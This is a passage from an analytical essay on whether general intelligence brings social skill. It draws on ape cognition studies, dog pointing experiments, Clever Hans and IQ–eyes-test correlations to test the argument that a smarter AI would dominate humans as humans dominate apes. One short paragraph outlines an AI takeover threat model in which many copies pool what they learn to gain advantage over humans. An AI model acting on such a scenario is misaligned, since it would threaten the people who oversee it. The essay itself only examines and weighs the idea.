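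The choice of social tasks may have favoured the children too. Herrmann and colleagues say they chose tasks relevant to taking part in a human culture. Apes look more capable in some other settings. Seed and Tomasello (2010), in *Primate Cognition*, describe chimpanzees who hid their approach from a competitor when both wanted the same food, and others who reacted differently to a person who wouldn't give them food and a person who couldn't. They also predicted that researchers would confirm that other primates can't understand false beliefs, but seven years later Leavens and colleagues listed a newer experiment on apes as a refutation of that view. So when apes fail a social test, the cause may be a flaw in the test.

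Still, most of these objections don't support the general intelligence hypothesis. If the children did better because of their upbringing, they had more social practice rather than more general ability. And if we exclude the social scores as unfair, we are left with the physical scores, where the children had almost no advantage to attribute to greater general intelligence.

The objection that most helps the case for general intelligence is that the chimpanzees were older. They were ten years old on average and had had much longer than the toddlers to learn about sticks, food and hiding places. If a child knows as much about objects at two and a half as a chimpanzee does at ten, the child may be the better learner in general. But the chimpanzees had also had longer to learn about other minds, so the age difference doesn't explain why they matched the toddlers on the physical tasks but were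 far behind on the social ones.

### A general factor in animals

The 2007 result may seem to conflict with evidence of a general factor, something like g, within many animal species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of one in mice, dogs, some birds and non-human primates, and Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) give evidence of one in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, one factor accounts for 30% to 60% of the variation in performance in recent animal studies, compared with about 40% in humans.

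In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) call the presence of general intelligence "a major evolutionary puzzle". If evolution gives animals particular skills for particular problems, such as exceptional memory in birds that hide food, it isn't obvious why an animal that is good at one thing should be good at others.

Some researchers who responded to Burkart and colleagues deny that the correlations show any such ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, say that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, so we can't use it to infer how the underlying mental processes work or how they evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017), who also have concerns about ranking species by mental ability, make a similar point in the title of their response, *An all-positive correlation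 matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Kovacs and Conway have the same doubts about g in humans. A further problem with animals is that an experimenter can't explain the task to them. If they learn every task in a battery by trial and error, a general factor may only measure how fast they learn that way.

In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children* (2010), Herrmann's team used factor analysis to study how scores on 15 tasks from the ape battery varied among chimpanzees and among children. Both species had a similar factor for spatial problems. The chimpanzees' only other factor covered both physical and social tasks, while the children had separate factors for the two. The evidence for a broad ability that covers both objects and other minds is therefore better for chimpanzees than for children.

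This one analysis does not deserve much weight. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026) describes a longer study, in which researchers gave six tasks to 48 apes from four species, in ten sessions over a year and a half. Stable characteristics of the individual ape predicted performance better than passing circumstances or group membership did. This makes it more credible that tests can measure lasting differences between apes, but not that a single ability explains them. According to Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence*, the study also showed how little researchers yet understand about the basic structure of ape cognition.

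But the pattern Herrmann and colleagues found is compatible with chimpanzees and children each having a strong general factor. The individuals in the table below are invented, but each group has the same averages as in the experiment.

| | Physical score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee A | 60 | 28 |
| Chimpanzee B | 68 | 36 |
| Chimpanzee C | 76 | 44 |
| Child A | 60 | 66 |
| Child B | 68 | 74 |
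| Child C | 76 | 82 |

Within each species, individuals who do better on object tasks also do better on social tasks, and the correlation is perfect. Yet the children have no advantage on object tasks and a 38-point advantage on social tasks. The correlation within a single species doesn't reveal this advantage, because adding the same number to every child's social score leaves the correlation unchanged.

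In this example, chimpanzees with more general ability also have more social skill, which is consistent with the correlation claim. But chimpanzee C is as good with objects as the best child and scores far below the worst child on social tasks. This illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that a correlation within one species needn't hold for other kinds of mind.

Other researchers have looked for a general factor across species, written as a capital G, by asking whether species that do well on one kind of task also do well on others. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, find that cognitive differences among primate species are mostly differences in G. They also argue that in humans g is involved in social problems, such as detecting cheats, that other psychologists attribute to specialized mental modules.

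This is better evidence for the general intelligence hypothesis than correlations within a species, because it concerns how primate minds came to differ. But a strong trend across many species can have exceptions, and humans could be one. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, also warns that it is unclear whether the correlations across primate species come from shared mental mechanisms or from something irrelevant.

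### Social learning and human power over apes

Adult humans are far better than chimpanzees at both physical and social tasks. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, much of their advantage with objects comes from social skill. Toddlers who are good at watching and copying others learn to use tools, then pick up a language with its ready-made categories, and later learn to work with written numbers. Herrmann and colleagues say that a child who grew up outside any human culture "would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills". Nobody can deliberately run that experiment, so this is more a prediction of the theory than evidence for it.

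The evidence about particular skills is better. Boesch describes how the Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea counted to 27 by naming parts of the body, starting with one thumb. They couldn't solve addition problems that went beyond 27. From 1961, missionaries and government officers brought in money and shops, and the Oksapmin gradually took up a more Western way of counting. They are very unlikely to have become more intelligent in so short a time. They learned a better method from other people, most of whom had learned it from someone else.

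In their reply to the critics, Herrmann's team also say that children tend to follow the exact steps of a demonstration, while apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way. Copying every step can be useful, even if the apes' approach sounds more intelligent, because it lets someone learn a technique without understanding why it works. Most people learn to bake bread this way. Tomasello (2018) says that later research has weakened this contrast between children and apes somewhat, so it may be a matter of degree.

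If the cultural reading is right, our power over chimpanzees is poor evidence that a more intelligent individual will dominate less intelligent ones. One person alone in a forest, with no tools or training, has very little power over a group of chimpanzees. Our power comes from guns, vehicles, fences and governments, and nobody could invent all of those from scratch in one lifetime. This is much better evidence that a group which builds up knowledge over generations and acts together will dominate one that does so much less.

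A defender of the original argument can reply, with good reason, that the capacity for culture is itself a mental ability. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how accumulated culture has shaped human thinking from how humans became so cultural in the first place, and "culture" can only answer the first question. Humans may have become so cultural because of a special set of social skills, or because of something broader, such as a talent for understanding hidden causes. Either would count as general intelligence on the broad definition.

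But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that matters for transfer, which is that our general cleverness made us good with both tools and minds. On the cultural reading, children are good with other people first, and this is a large part of how they become good with tools. A machine needn't develop in the same order, but we can't use the difference between humans and apes to argue that technical ability brings social ability with it.

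A different argument about AI still stands. Many copies of a system could share what any one of them learns, so together they might have the advantage over humans that humans have over apes, even if no single copy were a genius. But humans would still have their culture to draw on in dealing with an AI, while chimpanzees had nothing like it in dealing with humans.

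## Dogs and horses that read human signals

Dogs are better than chimpanzees at following a person's pointing finger to hidden food, but worse at solving problems about objects. This is hard to explain if social skill comes mainly from general intelligence. Researchers still disagree about where dogs get their ability to follow pointing, and a large study in 2023 raised doubts about how good they are at it.

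### The object-choice task

The standard test needs two identical cups, a piece of food, an experimenter and someone to hold the dog. A typical trial goes like this:

1. The experimenter shows the dog the food. Behind a small screen, she puts it under one of the cups, so the dog can't see which.
2. She takes the screen away and slides the cups about a metre apart.
3. She gives a signal, such as pointing at the right cup or turning her head to look at it.
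4. The handler lets go of the dog. The first cup it touches counts as its choice, and it gets the food if it is right.

The important measure is how far a dog scores above 50% over many trials. A dog that follows the signal in half the trials and guesses in the rest will score about 75%.

A dog might also find the food by smell. To prevent this, the ManyDogs Project (Espinosa and colleagues, 2023, *ManyDogs 1*) taped a treat inside both cups, so that both smelled of food. In other trials, with clean cups and no pointing, the dogs chose the right cup 51% of the time, about what chance would give, so smell wasn't helping them.

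### Dogs, wolves and chimpanzees

The best-known results come from *The domestication of social cognition in dogs* (Hare and colleagues, 2002). The experimenter first gave 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees an easy signal by reaching towards the right container, looking at it and putting a wooden block on it. Nine dogs used the signal, but only two chimpanzees did. To count as using it, an animal had to choose correctly in about 13 of 18 trials, which would happen by guessing about one time in twenty.

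The team then compared seven dogs with seven adult wolves raised by people. The table shows how many animals scored above chance with each signal.

| Signal | Dogs | Wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Looking, pointing and tapping | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Looking and pointing | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Pointing only | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| No signal | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The wolves' average was above chance when the experimenter looked and pointed, so some of them probably followed the signal some of the time. But the dogs did better with all three signals.

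The dogs' advantage over wolves was specific to human signals, much as the toddlers' advantage over apes was specific to social tasks. To check whether dogs were better at any game run by a human, the team let five dogs and five wolves watch a person hide food and made them wait before choosing. Four animals of each species passed, and the averages didn't differ.

The last experiment used 32 puppies between 9 and 26 weeks old. Some lived with families, while others had stayed in a kennel with their littermates and saw people for only a few minutes a day. Five of six kennel puppies used the looking-and-pointing signal, compared with three of six family puppies, and older puppies did no better than younger ones. This is evidence against the idea that dogs learn to read people through long experience, since the family puppies should then have done better.

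Hare and colleagues concluded that the skill evolved during domestication, because dogs that could predict people's behavior had an advantage. They rejected two alternatives, that dogs inherited the skill from wolves and that each dog learns it from living with people. These are strong conclusions to draw from seven wolves and a few dozen puppies, and later researchers have challenged both.

### Domestication, experience and motivation

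Domestication could have produced dogs' skill at reading human signals without anyone selecting for it. Hare and Tomasello (2005), in *Human-like social skills in dogs?*, suggest that selection first acted on fear and aggression towards humans, and that the social skills were a by-product.

Foxes provide a test of this idea. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, keeping those least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them. Nobody selected them for following gestures. In a 2005 study by Hare and others, young foxes from this line used human signals about as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes not bred for tameness. A change in how the foxes felt about people had apparently improved their scores on a test of social understanding.

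This makes it hard to tell skill from motivation, because an animal that isn't afraid of people may do better just because it looks at them. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021), which compared dog and wolf puppies aged 5 to 18 weeks, has the same problem. The dog puppies read human gestures better, but they were also more attracted to humans and made more eye contact. The two species did about equally well on memory and on inhibitory control, the ability to resist a tempting response. So general ability probably doesn't explain the dogs' advantage, but a greater interest in people might.

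There is also stronger evidence that experience matters than the 2002 study of puppies suggested. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, seven four-month-old wolves did no better than chance when a person pointed briefly from a distance, while seven dogs of the same age scored above chance. Eight adult wolves did as well as eight adult dogs. Wolves can evidently learn to follow a point, but they take longer than dogs.

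Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs*, agree that dogs respond to human gestures much as a child does. But in 2008 they had reported that wolves used to people followed a brief pointing gesture, while shelter dogs did not. They later found that shelter dogs could learn to follow it with extra training. If domestication were enough to make dogs follow the gesture, the shelter dogs should not have needed that training. However, many shelter dogs have had bad experiences with people, so some may have been too frightened or distracted to show what they could do.

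The best evidence that genes affect how well dogs read human signals comes from very young dogs. In 2021 Emily Bray and her colleagues tested 375 puppies at about eight weeks old, before most had left their littermates, and estimated that genes explained over 40% of the variation in how well they followed a person's pointing. This heritability estimate concerns differences among the puppies in that group. It doesn't explain why dogs in general differ from wolves, just as correlations among chimpanzees couldn't explain why children differ from chimpanzees.

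These explanations are compatible. Domestication may have made puppies unafraid of people and inclined to watch them, which would give them far more practice than a wolf gets. This fits the learning claim, but an animal's interest in people may matter as much as how fast it learns.

The chimpanzees' performance is harder to explain, since most of those that eventually succeed need dozens of trials. Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, consider two possible reasons. The chimpanzees may think that the person is pointing at the cup rather than at the food inside it, or they may not understand that someone is trying to inform them. So instead of hiding food, an experimenter pointed at one of two visible objects that she wanted the animal to fetch. The 32 dogs could use these points but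 the 20 chimpanzees couldn't, so confusion about the cup doesn't fully explain the chimpanzees' difficulty.

Dogs may follow human signals without understanding what the person is thinking. They may take a point as an order to go somewhere, according to the review *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs*. But in one study it describes, dogs followed children's pointing as often as adults' and ignored both when they had better information. In 2025, Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues still called the question controversial in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs’ understanding of human referential communication*.

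### The ManyDogs replication

Most of these experiments used a few dozen animals or fewer. The ManyDogs Project, an international group of laboratories, formed to run the same experiments on much larger samples. For its first study, 20 research sites tested 704 dogs, and 455 of them completed all the trials and met the conditions for the analysis.

Each dog had eight trials with each of two kinds of pointing. Before she pointed, the experimenter either made eye contact and spoke in a high-pitched voice, or looked down and cleared her throat. Human infants follow a point only if the person first makes clear that she is addressing them, so the researchers predicted that dogs would follow only the points that came after eye contact and speech.

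The dogs chose correctly in 53% of trials after the friendly signal and 52% after the other. Both scores were reliably above chance, but the effects were tiny. Dogs that followed the point in about 5 trials out of 100 and guessed in the rest would score about the same. Many dogs seem to have just preferred one side.

We also can't tell from the near-equal scores whether dogs care about being addressed, because a dog that hardly follows either kind of point can't show a preference between them.

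The difficulty of the gesture could explain only part of this result. The experimenter pointed across her body for two seconds and never looked at the cup. In the 2002 experiments, the experimenter's finger came within 15 centimetres of the bowl, about half the distance in the new study, and the signal that worked best also included a look and a tap. But the ManyDogs Project cites two earlier studies in which dogs got about 70% right with a similar gesture, even though the finger stayed 120 centimetres from the cup and the point lasted only one second.

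The earlier scores may have been too high. Before the ManyDogs researchers collected their data, they set their methods and analysis, and a journal provisionally accepted the study. They cite a finding that 44% of studies done this way report positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. If journals mostly publish experiments in which dogs succeed, the published average will exaggerate what dogs can do. The new sample had problems too, since a third of the dogs didn't finish and many teams said their dogs were more anxious than before the pandemic.

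The project didn't test wolves or chimpanzees, so its result has little bearing on how dogs compare with other species. It also doesn't show that dogs can't follow pointing. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, dogs in five countries chose correctly in 59% to 76% of trials after a point, although the scores in Vanuatu and Peru weren't reliably above chance. Dogs do follow some human signals, but there is much less support for the idea that they understand pointing in general, as a child does, and can apply that understanding to whatever gesture a stranger uses.

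The project also gives reason for caution about differences between individual dogs, because a dog's score on odd-numbered trials barely predicted its score on even-numbered ones. The project's heritability estimates were close to zero, but too uncertain to contradict the high figure for puppies.

### Clever Hans

The ManyDogs handlers were supposed to close their eyes while the experimenter hid the food and pointed. Researchers take this precaution because the horse Clever Hans found answers by reading cues that people gave unintentionally. At 12 of the 20 sites the handlers kept their eyes open, and at eight of these some saw where the food was. The dogs at those eight sites did no better, so their handlers probably didn't give the answer away.

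In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, showed the public a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. If someone asked him for the sum of two numbers, Hans tapped the answer with his hoof. He also seemed to read, tell the time and spell out words with a code of taps. In 1904 a group of experts, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined Hans and found no trick. He often gave the right answer to strangers even when von Osten wasn't there.

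Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, which he published in 1907. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans usually tapped the right number when the questioner had seen the card, but usually failed when only Hans could see it. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans nearly always got it wrong. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

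Hans therefore needed to see somebody who knew the answer. Pfungst worked out why by watching the questioners instead of the horse. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose, and he could get Hans to start and stop whenever he liked, whatever the question.

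He also took the horse's place. People stood in front of him and thought of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched for the movement. He could find the number for nearly all of them, and most did not know they had moved.

The observers missed their own signals partly because the movements were so small and partly because they were watching the hoof. They were also looking for a trick by von Osten, and when Hans answered strangers correctly, they rightly took this as evidence against one. But the strangers also knew the answers and waited for the right tap, so they made the same movements as von Osten.

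Skill at arithmetic did not stop questioners from unintentionally cueing the horse, since they had to work out the answer before they could reveal it. Pfungst found it hard to stop making the movements even after he had discovered them. People did eventually use their intelligence to solve the problem, but they did it by devising an experiment that separated what the horse knew from what the questioner knew, which watching the horse more closely could not have done.

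Hans couldn't add, but he was very sensitive to people's movements. Von Osten had rewarded him with food for correct answers over years of lessons, so Hans had plenty of feedback on which movements mattered. He didn't need to know that people were thinking of numbers, or even that they had minds. The dogs may not need to know this either, and a high score on the object-choice task doesn't show whether they do.

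### How well people read dogs

Some studies suggest that dogs can read human emotions. The review *Let’s talk about “talking” dogs!* describes experiments in which dogs distinguished human facial expressions and tones of voice, and matched the expressions to the tones. Since people are far more intelligent than dogs, we might expect them to read dogs' emotions at least as well.

Owners read their dogs well when the dog is trying to show them something. In the five-country study, owners had to work out from their dog's behaviour where a person had hidden food. They were right 56% of the time in Germany, 43% in Peru and 82% in Vanuatu, compared with 25% expected by chance. Vanuatu's owners did well although their dogs had the lowest average at following a human point.

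People seem to find dogs' emotions harder to read. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne at Arizona State University filmed Molinaro's family dog, Oliver, as her father did things Oliver probably liked, such as showing him his leash, or probably disliked, such as scolding him gently. They also made versions of the videos that showed only Oliver, on a black background. According to a report in the NZ Herald, hundreds of students rated his mood. When they could see the whole scene, they rated him as happier in the pleasant situations. When they could see only the dog, they rated him as equally happy in both.

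In the second experiment, the researchers combined Oliver's reaction to one thing with footage of another, so that when he had been looking at a vacuum cleaner, he seemed to be looking at his leash. They also swapped one pleasant situation for another and one unpleasant one for another, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Dogs are 'Man's Best Friend,' but Can We Ever Truly Know How* (2025). In every version, viewers rated how good he felt according to the situation on the screen. Yet most said they had based their answers on the dog's behaviour, as Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports.

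Wynne told the newspaper that people have "a big blind spot" around the dog himself. The results are compatible with that but don't establish it, because the researchers used only one dog, 14-year-old Oliver, and only mild situations. Oliver may not have looked very different when he was happy and when he wasn't. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) presents a pair of clips in which he reacts the same way and only the object changes, so viewers can use only the object to judge how he feels.

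Even when a dog's behaviour carries information, it can be reasonable to give the situation more weight. Suppose nine dogs in ten are happy to see a leash, and this dog is behaving in a way that is twice as common in unhappy dogs as in happy ones. The odds that it is happy fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, which is a probability of about 82%. Scenes outside a laboratory have not been edited, so a person who reasons this way will usually be right.

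The habit does harm when the cause is out of sight. Faunalytics gives the example of a dog in pain with nothing nearby to explain it. An owner who sees a familiar room and a full food bowl may conclude that everything is fine.

The experiments didn't measure the students' intelligence, so we can't say whether the more intelligent ones did better. But knowing more about dogs didn't seem to help. Viewers with more experience of dogs were less likely to recognize the negative states, perhaps because they expected a dog to be happy. Much of what people know about dogs is what dogs like and dislike, and this knowledge misled people when the researchers changed the scene.

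Feedback may explain the difference between finding food and judging moods. An owner who follows her dog to the wrong cupboard finds out at once that she misunderstood. If she mistakes its fear for guilt, nothing corrects her, and she can keep making the same mistake for the dog's whole life. Scientists have a similar difficulty, because a dog can't report how it feels. *Modifying the Attention Bias Test to Assess the Emotional State of Dogs* describes attempts to address this by comparing behaviour with physical measures such as heart rate. Without some independent check of this kind, nobody could train people to read dogs' moods or measure how well they do it.

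## Intelligence test scores and skill at reading other people

Skill at reading people should be easier to test than skill at reading dogs, because people can say how they feel. Psychologists have been trying to test it for about a century. If people with higher intelligence scores also do better on these tests, that supports the correlation claim.

### Thorndike's social intelligence

The psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into three kinds in *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920). Mechanical intelligence deals with things such as boats and lathes, and abstract intelligence deals with words, numbers and scientific laws. Social intelligence is the ability to "understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". This definition includes influencing people, but most of the tests below measure only understanding.

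Thorndike thought that someone who is notably good in one respect will usually be above average in others, but that the correlation is far from perfect. The best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman because he can't handle people. Thorndike expected more consistency within social intelligence, so he thought a successful politician would usually have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. He gave no figures for these claims.

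The psychologist Edward Thorndike suggested testing children with photographs of women's faces and questions such as "Which lady is worried?", but he doubted that pictures could replace real people. He wrote that social intelligence needs someone to respond to and time to adapt, and that it "eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory".

About twenty years later his son, Robert Thorndike, noted that psychologists had produced many tests of abstract intelligence but far fewer of social intelligence. Critics had already attacked one of the best-known social tests, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, for its low correlation with other tests.

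Another problem with tests that use words is that people with better verbal ability may score higher whatever they know about people. In the Hinting Task, for example, one character tells another, "I want to wear that blue shirt but it's very creased", and the test-taker explains what the speaker is really asking for. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of people with schizophrenia in which scores on this task correlated with verbal ability at 0.54.

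### How the tests work

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or eyes test, was meant to depend less on reasoning in words. Researchers at Cambridge published the current version in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs, each showing only a person's eyes. For each one, the test-taker picks one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. The Transmitter's article *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* gives an example in which the choices are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and the right answer is "distrustful".

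The test's creators decided on the right answers like this:

1. They cut photographs of eyes out of magazines and chose a "correct" word and three "incorrect" ones for each.
2. They showed each item to eight judges. If at least five picked the "correct" word and no more than two picked the same "incorrect" one, they kept the item. Otherwise they changed the words and tried again with new judges.
3. They gave the 40 items that survived to 225 people, and kept an item if at least half chose the "correct" word and no more than a quarter chose the same "incorrect" one. Four items failed.

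The right answer is the one that most people in a British sample agreed with, not a report from the person in the photograph. Someone who reads faces well enough to see what the majority missed therefore loses a point. This may not matter much when comparing ordinary people, but it makes the test a poor way to detect exceptional skill.

Ability tests of emotional intelligence cover more than faces. The best known, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, also has questions about what causes feelings and how to manage them. In an invented example of such a question, a man's friend has just got the job they both applied for, and the test-taker chooses which of four things the friend could say would best keep the friendship going. Here too, someone has to decide which answer is right, which is harder than in arithmetic.

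Self-report questionnaires are also said to measure emotional intelligence, but they ask people to rate themselves on statements such as "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", an example from Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence*. This is very easy to agree with, and someone who constantly misreads people may not know it. The answers also overlap heavily with personality. Joseph and Newman's *Emotional Intelligence* (2010), a large review, therefore treats ability tests and the questionnaires that mix in other traits as measures of two different things. Only the ability tests can show whether intelligent people are better at reading others, because the questionnaires measure how good people think they are at it.

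### Correlations with general intelligence

Baker and colleagues combined 77 correlations between the eyes test and intelligence tests, from 3,583 people. The average correlation was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.29. Individual correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.80, a spread we would expect because many of the samples had only about 20 people, and 64 of the 77 were positive. The test's creators had reported no significant correlation and suggested that the test was independent of general intelligence, which now looks wrong.

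Other tests give similar figures. In *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, Murphy and Hall (2011) found an average correlation of 0.19 across 38 samples with 2,988 people. The tests measured how accurately people judge strangers, and some included voices and moving bodies. Baker and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.22 between emotional intelligence and general mental ability.

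Some psychologists classify emotional intelligence as a part of intelligence. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, propose adding it as a broad ability to a standard hierarchy that has specific skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle and g at the top. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, found further support for this using different tests with 830 people.

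This classification is compatible with a modest correlation. A broad ability can belong to the hierarchy and still vary a good deal independently of g. For example, someone can be very good at mental rotation without having a high IQ. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that social skill is part of intelligence, a person with a very high IQ may not have much of it.

### Doubts about the eyes test

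In 2019 researchers showed people the 36 photographs without the four words and asked them to describe the mental state themselves. Fewer than 10% of the answers were close in meaning to the "correct" word, and only about 40% agreed with it on whether the state was positive, negative or neutral. People get about 70% right when they can see the four words. In another study, people who saw the "distrustful" photograph without the words rated it as positive on average, although all four choices are negative. Many test-takers may be ruling out the worst words rather than reading the eyes.

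Ruling out words on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test takes vocabulary and some reasoning. Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, found that scores on a shortened version were strongly related to vocabulary but only moderately related to other measures of emotion perception. The evidence is mixed on whether scores are more closely related to verbal than to non-verbal ability. Peterson and Miller (2012), in *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences*, found a correlation of 0.49 with verbal IQ and only 0.18 with non-verbal IQ, but the two correlations were practically equal across the studies Baker and colleagues collected.

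The 36 items also correlate only weakly with one another. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues reanalysed nine datasets of 558 to 9,267 people each in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (2025). In the median dataset, the average correlation between two items was 0.12. If a single skill decided most of the answers, people who got one item right would be much more likely than others to get the next one right too.

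Brett Murphy and Judith Hall don't think psychologists should give up on the test. In *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray* (2024), a reply to an earlier review by Higgins and others, they argue that the critics pay too much attention to how the items correlate with each other and too little to whether scores relate to other things as a measure of social skill should. Higgins and others stood by their verdict in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2025).

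The two main criticisms of the eyes test imply opposite errors in its correlation of 0.24 with intelligence. If scores partly reflect vocabulary, 0.24 overstates how much better intelligent people are at reading faces. Random error in the scores would instead make 0.24 too low, because it weakens any correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If the eyes test has a reliability of 0.6 and the IQ test 0.9, the corrected figure is 0.24 / √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.33. We don't know which error is larger.

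### What to expect from someone with a very high IQ

Suppose general intelligence correlates with social skill at r, and someone is z standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If the relationship is a straight line, our best guess is that the person's social skill is r × z standard deviations above the mean. People with the same intelligence will vary around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

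An IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above the mean (z = 3), a score that about one person in 740 will reach or exceed. With r = 0.24, the best guess for such a person's skill at reading other people is 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 76% of people. The standard deviation around that guess is √(1 − 0.0576) = 0.97, almost as large as in the whole population. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve.

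| Correlation | Best guess | Range for 95% of such people | Share below average in social skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (eyes test with Wechsler IQ tests) | 0.45 | −1.49 to 2.39 | 32% |
| 0.19 (judging strangers) | 0.57 | −1.35 to 2.49 | 28% |
| 0.24 (eyes test, all studies) | 0.72 | −1.18 to 2.62 | 23% |
| 0.32 (eyes test with other IQ tests) | 0.96 | −0.90 to 2.82 | 16% |
| 0.50 (hypothetical) | 1.50 | −0.20 to 3.20 | 4% |

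According to *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability*, average scores on the eyes test in several earlier studies ranged from 26.2 to 28.0 out of 36, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the average is 27, we should expect someone with an IQ of 145 to get two or three more items right than an average person.

The correlation is consistent with some brilliant people having poor social skills. At r = 0.24, nearly a quarter of people with an IQ of 145 would be below average at reading others. But about 5% of people with that IQ would be in the top 1% for social skill, five times the rate in the general population.

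The idea of the clever but awkward person may also come from particular professions. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which humanities students did better on the eyes test than physical science students, and people in law and the visual arts scored above average while people in computing did not. The awkwardness people notice in physicists and programmers may therefore reflect who enters those fields more than how high intelligence affects social skill.

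### What limits the calculation

The samples may not have the same range of intelligence as the population. If a study tests only students at a selective university, their IQs are all fairly high and vary less, which lowers the correlation with social skill. For example, if the students' IQs have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, a correlation of 0.24 among them would imply about 0.35 in the general population. Other samples may raise the correlation instead. Some studies in the meta-analysis combined people with schizophrenia or brain injuries with healthy volunteers, which raises the correlation if the patients do worse on both tests.

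There is also very little data about people with an IQ of 145. We would expect about five in a sample of 3,583 people from the general population. The straight line is therefore based almost entirely on people nearer the middle, and Kovacs and Conway point out that correlations between mental tests tend to be weaker among high scorers. Scores on the eyes test also can't distinguish well between people at the top, because full marks are only about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

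It would be a much bigger mistake to use the formula for an AI. If we give a machine a z of 100, it predicts social skill 24 standard deviations above the human mean. The arithmetic is right but the answer means nothing, because the correlation describes how people differ from one another, and nobody has ever been close to that score. As with the invented chimpanzees and toddlers in the earlier table, a correlation within one group tells us nothing about the gap between that group and another. (Language models also take emotional intelligence tests, but their scores need separate treatment.)

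We can't test the sufficiency claim with the human figures either, because everyone who took these tests had spent a lifetime among other people. The figures are compatible with the learning claim: intelligent people may learn a bit more from the same conversations, which would explain the correlation of about 0.2. To find out, we would need to follow people as they learn rather than test them once.

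### Social skill at work and in teams

People can be good at labelling feelings without getting anything done with other people. A second Emotion Researcher article, also called *Emotional Intelligence*, reports how much ability tests of emotional intelligence improve predictions of job performance based on IQ and personality. They explain an extra 0.2% of the variation in Joseph and Newman's analysis and 0.4% in another review. In jobs that require workers to manage emotions, they explain an extra 1.5%.

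Percentages of variation make small effects look smaller than they are. An extra 1.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between job performance and the part of emotional intelligence that IQ and personality don't predict. This correlation is weak, but a company that hires thousands of people for such jobs might find it useful. The 0.2% for jobs in general corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04. Regulating emotions is the ability that matters most for emotional work, and it is closer to Thorndike's "manage" than to his "understand".

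The best evidence that social skill helps beyond IQ comes from teams. For their 2021 paper *Team Players*, the economists Ben Weidmann and David Deming randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's results from its members' individual skills. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. These "team players" scored higher than others on the eyes test but didn't have higher IQs. Weidmann and Deming estimated that social skill improved a team's results about as much as IQ did, although their measure of social skill was partly based on the team results.

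Random assignment makes this much more convincing than a comparison of existing teams, where good colleagues may have joined good groups. Murphy and Hall want critics of the eyes test to consider this kind of evidence. If the test measured only vocabulary and reasoning, it would be surprising if high scorers improved their teams without having higher IQs. The test seems to measure something socially useful, though perhaps not the ability to recognize distrust from someone's eyes.

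One possible reason the team result differs from the 0.2% for individual jobs is that social skill often improves other people's work. Weidmann and Deming found some evidence that team players get their teammates to try harder. A manager who rates each employee separately could credit that extra effort to the teammates.

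## Intelligence test scores of politicians and chief executives

Sweden has unusually good data on the intelligence of people in power. For decades, nearly every young man there took the same intelligence test for the army, and economists later matched the scores to the men's careers.

### The Swedish enlistment test

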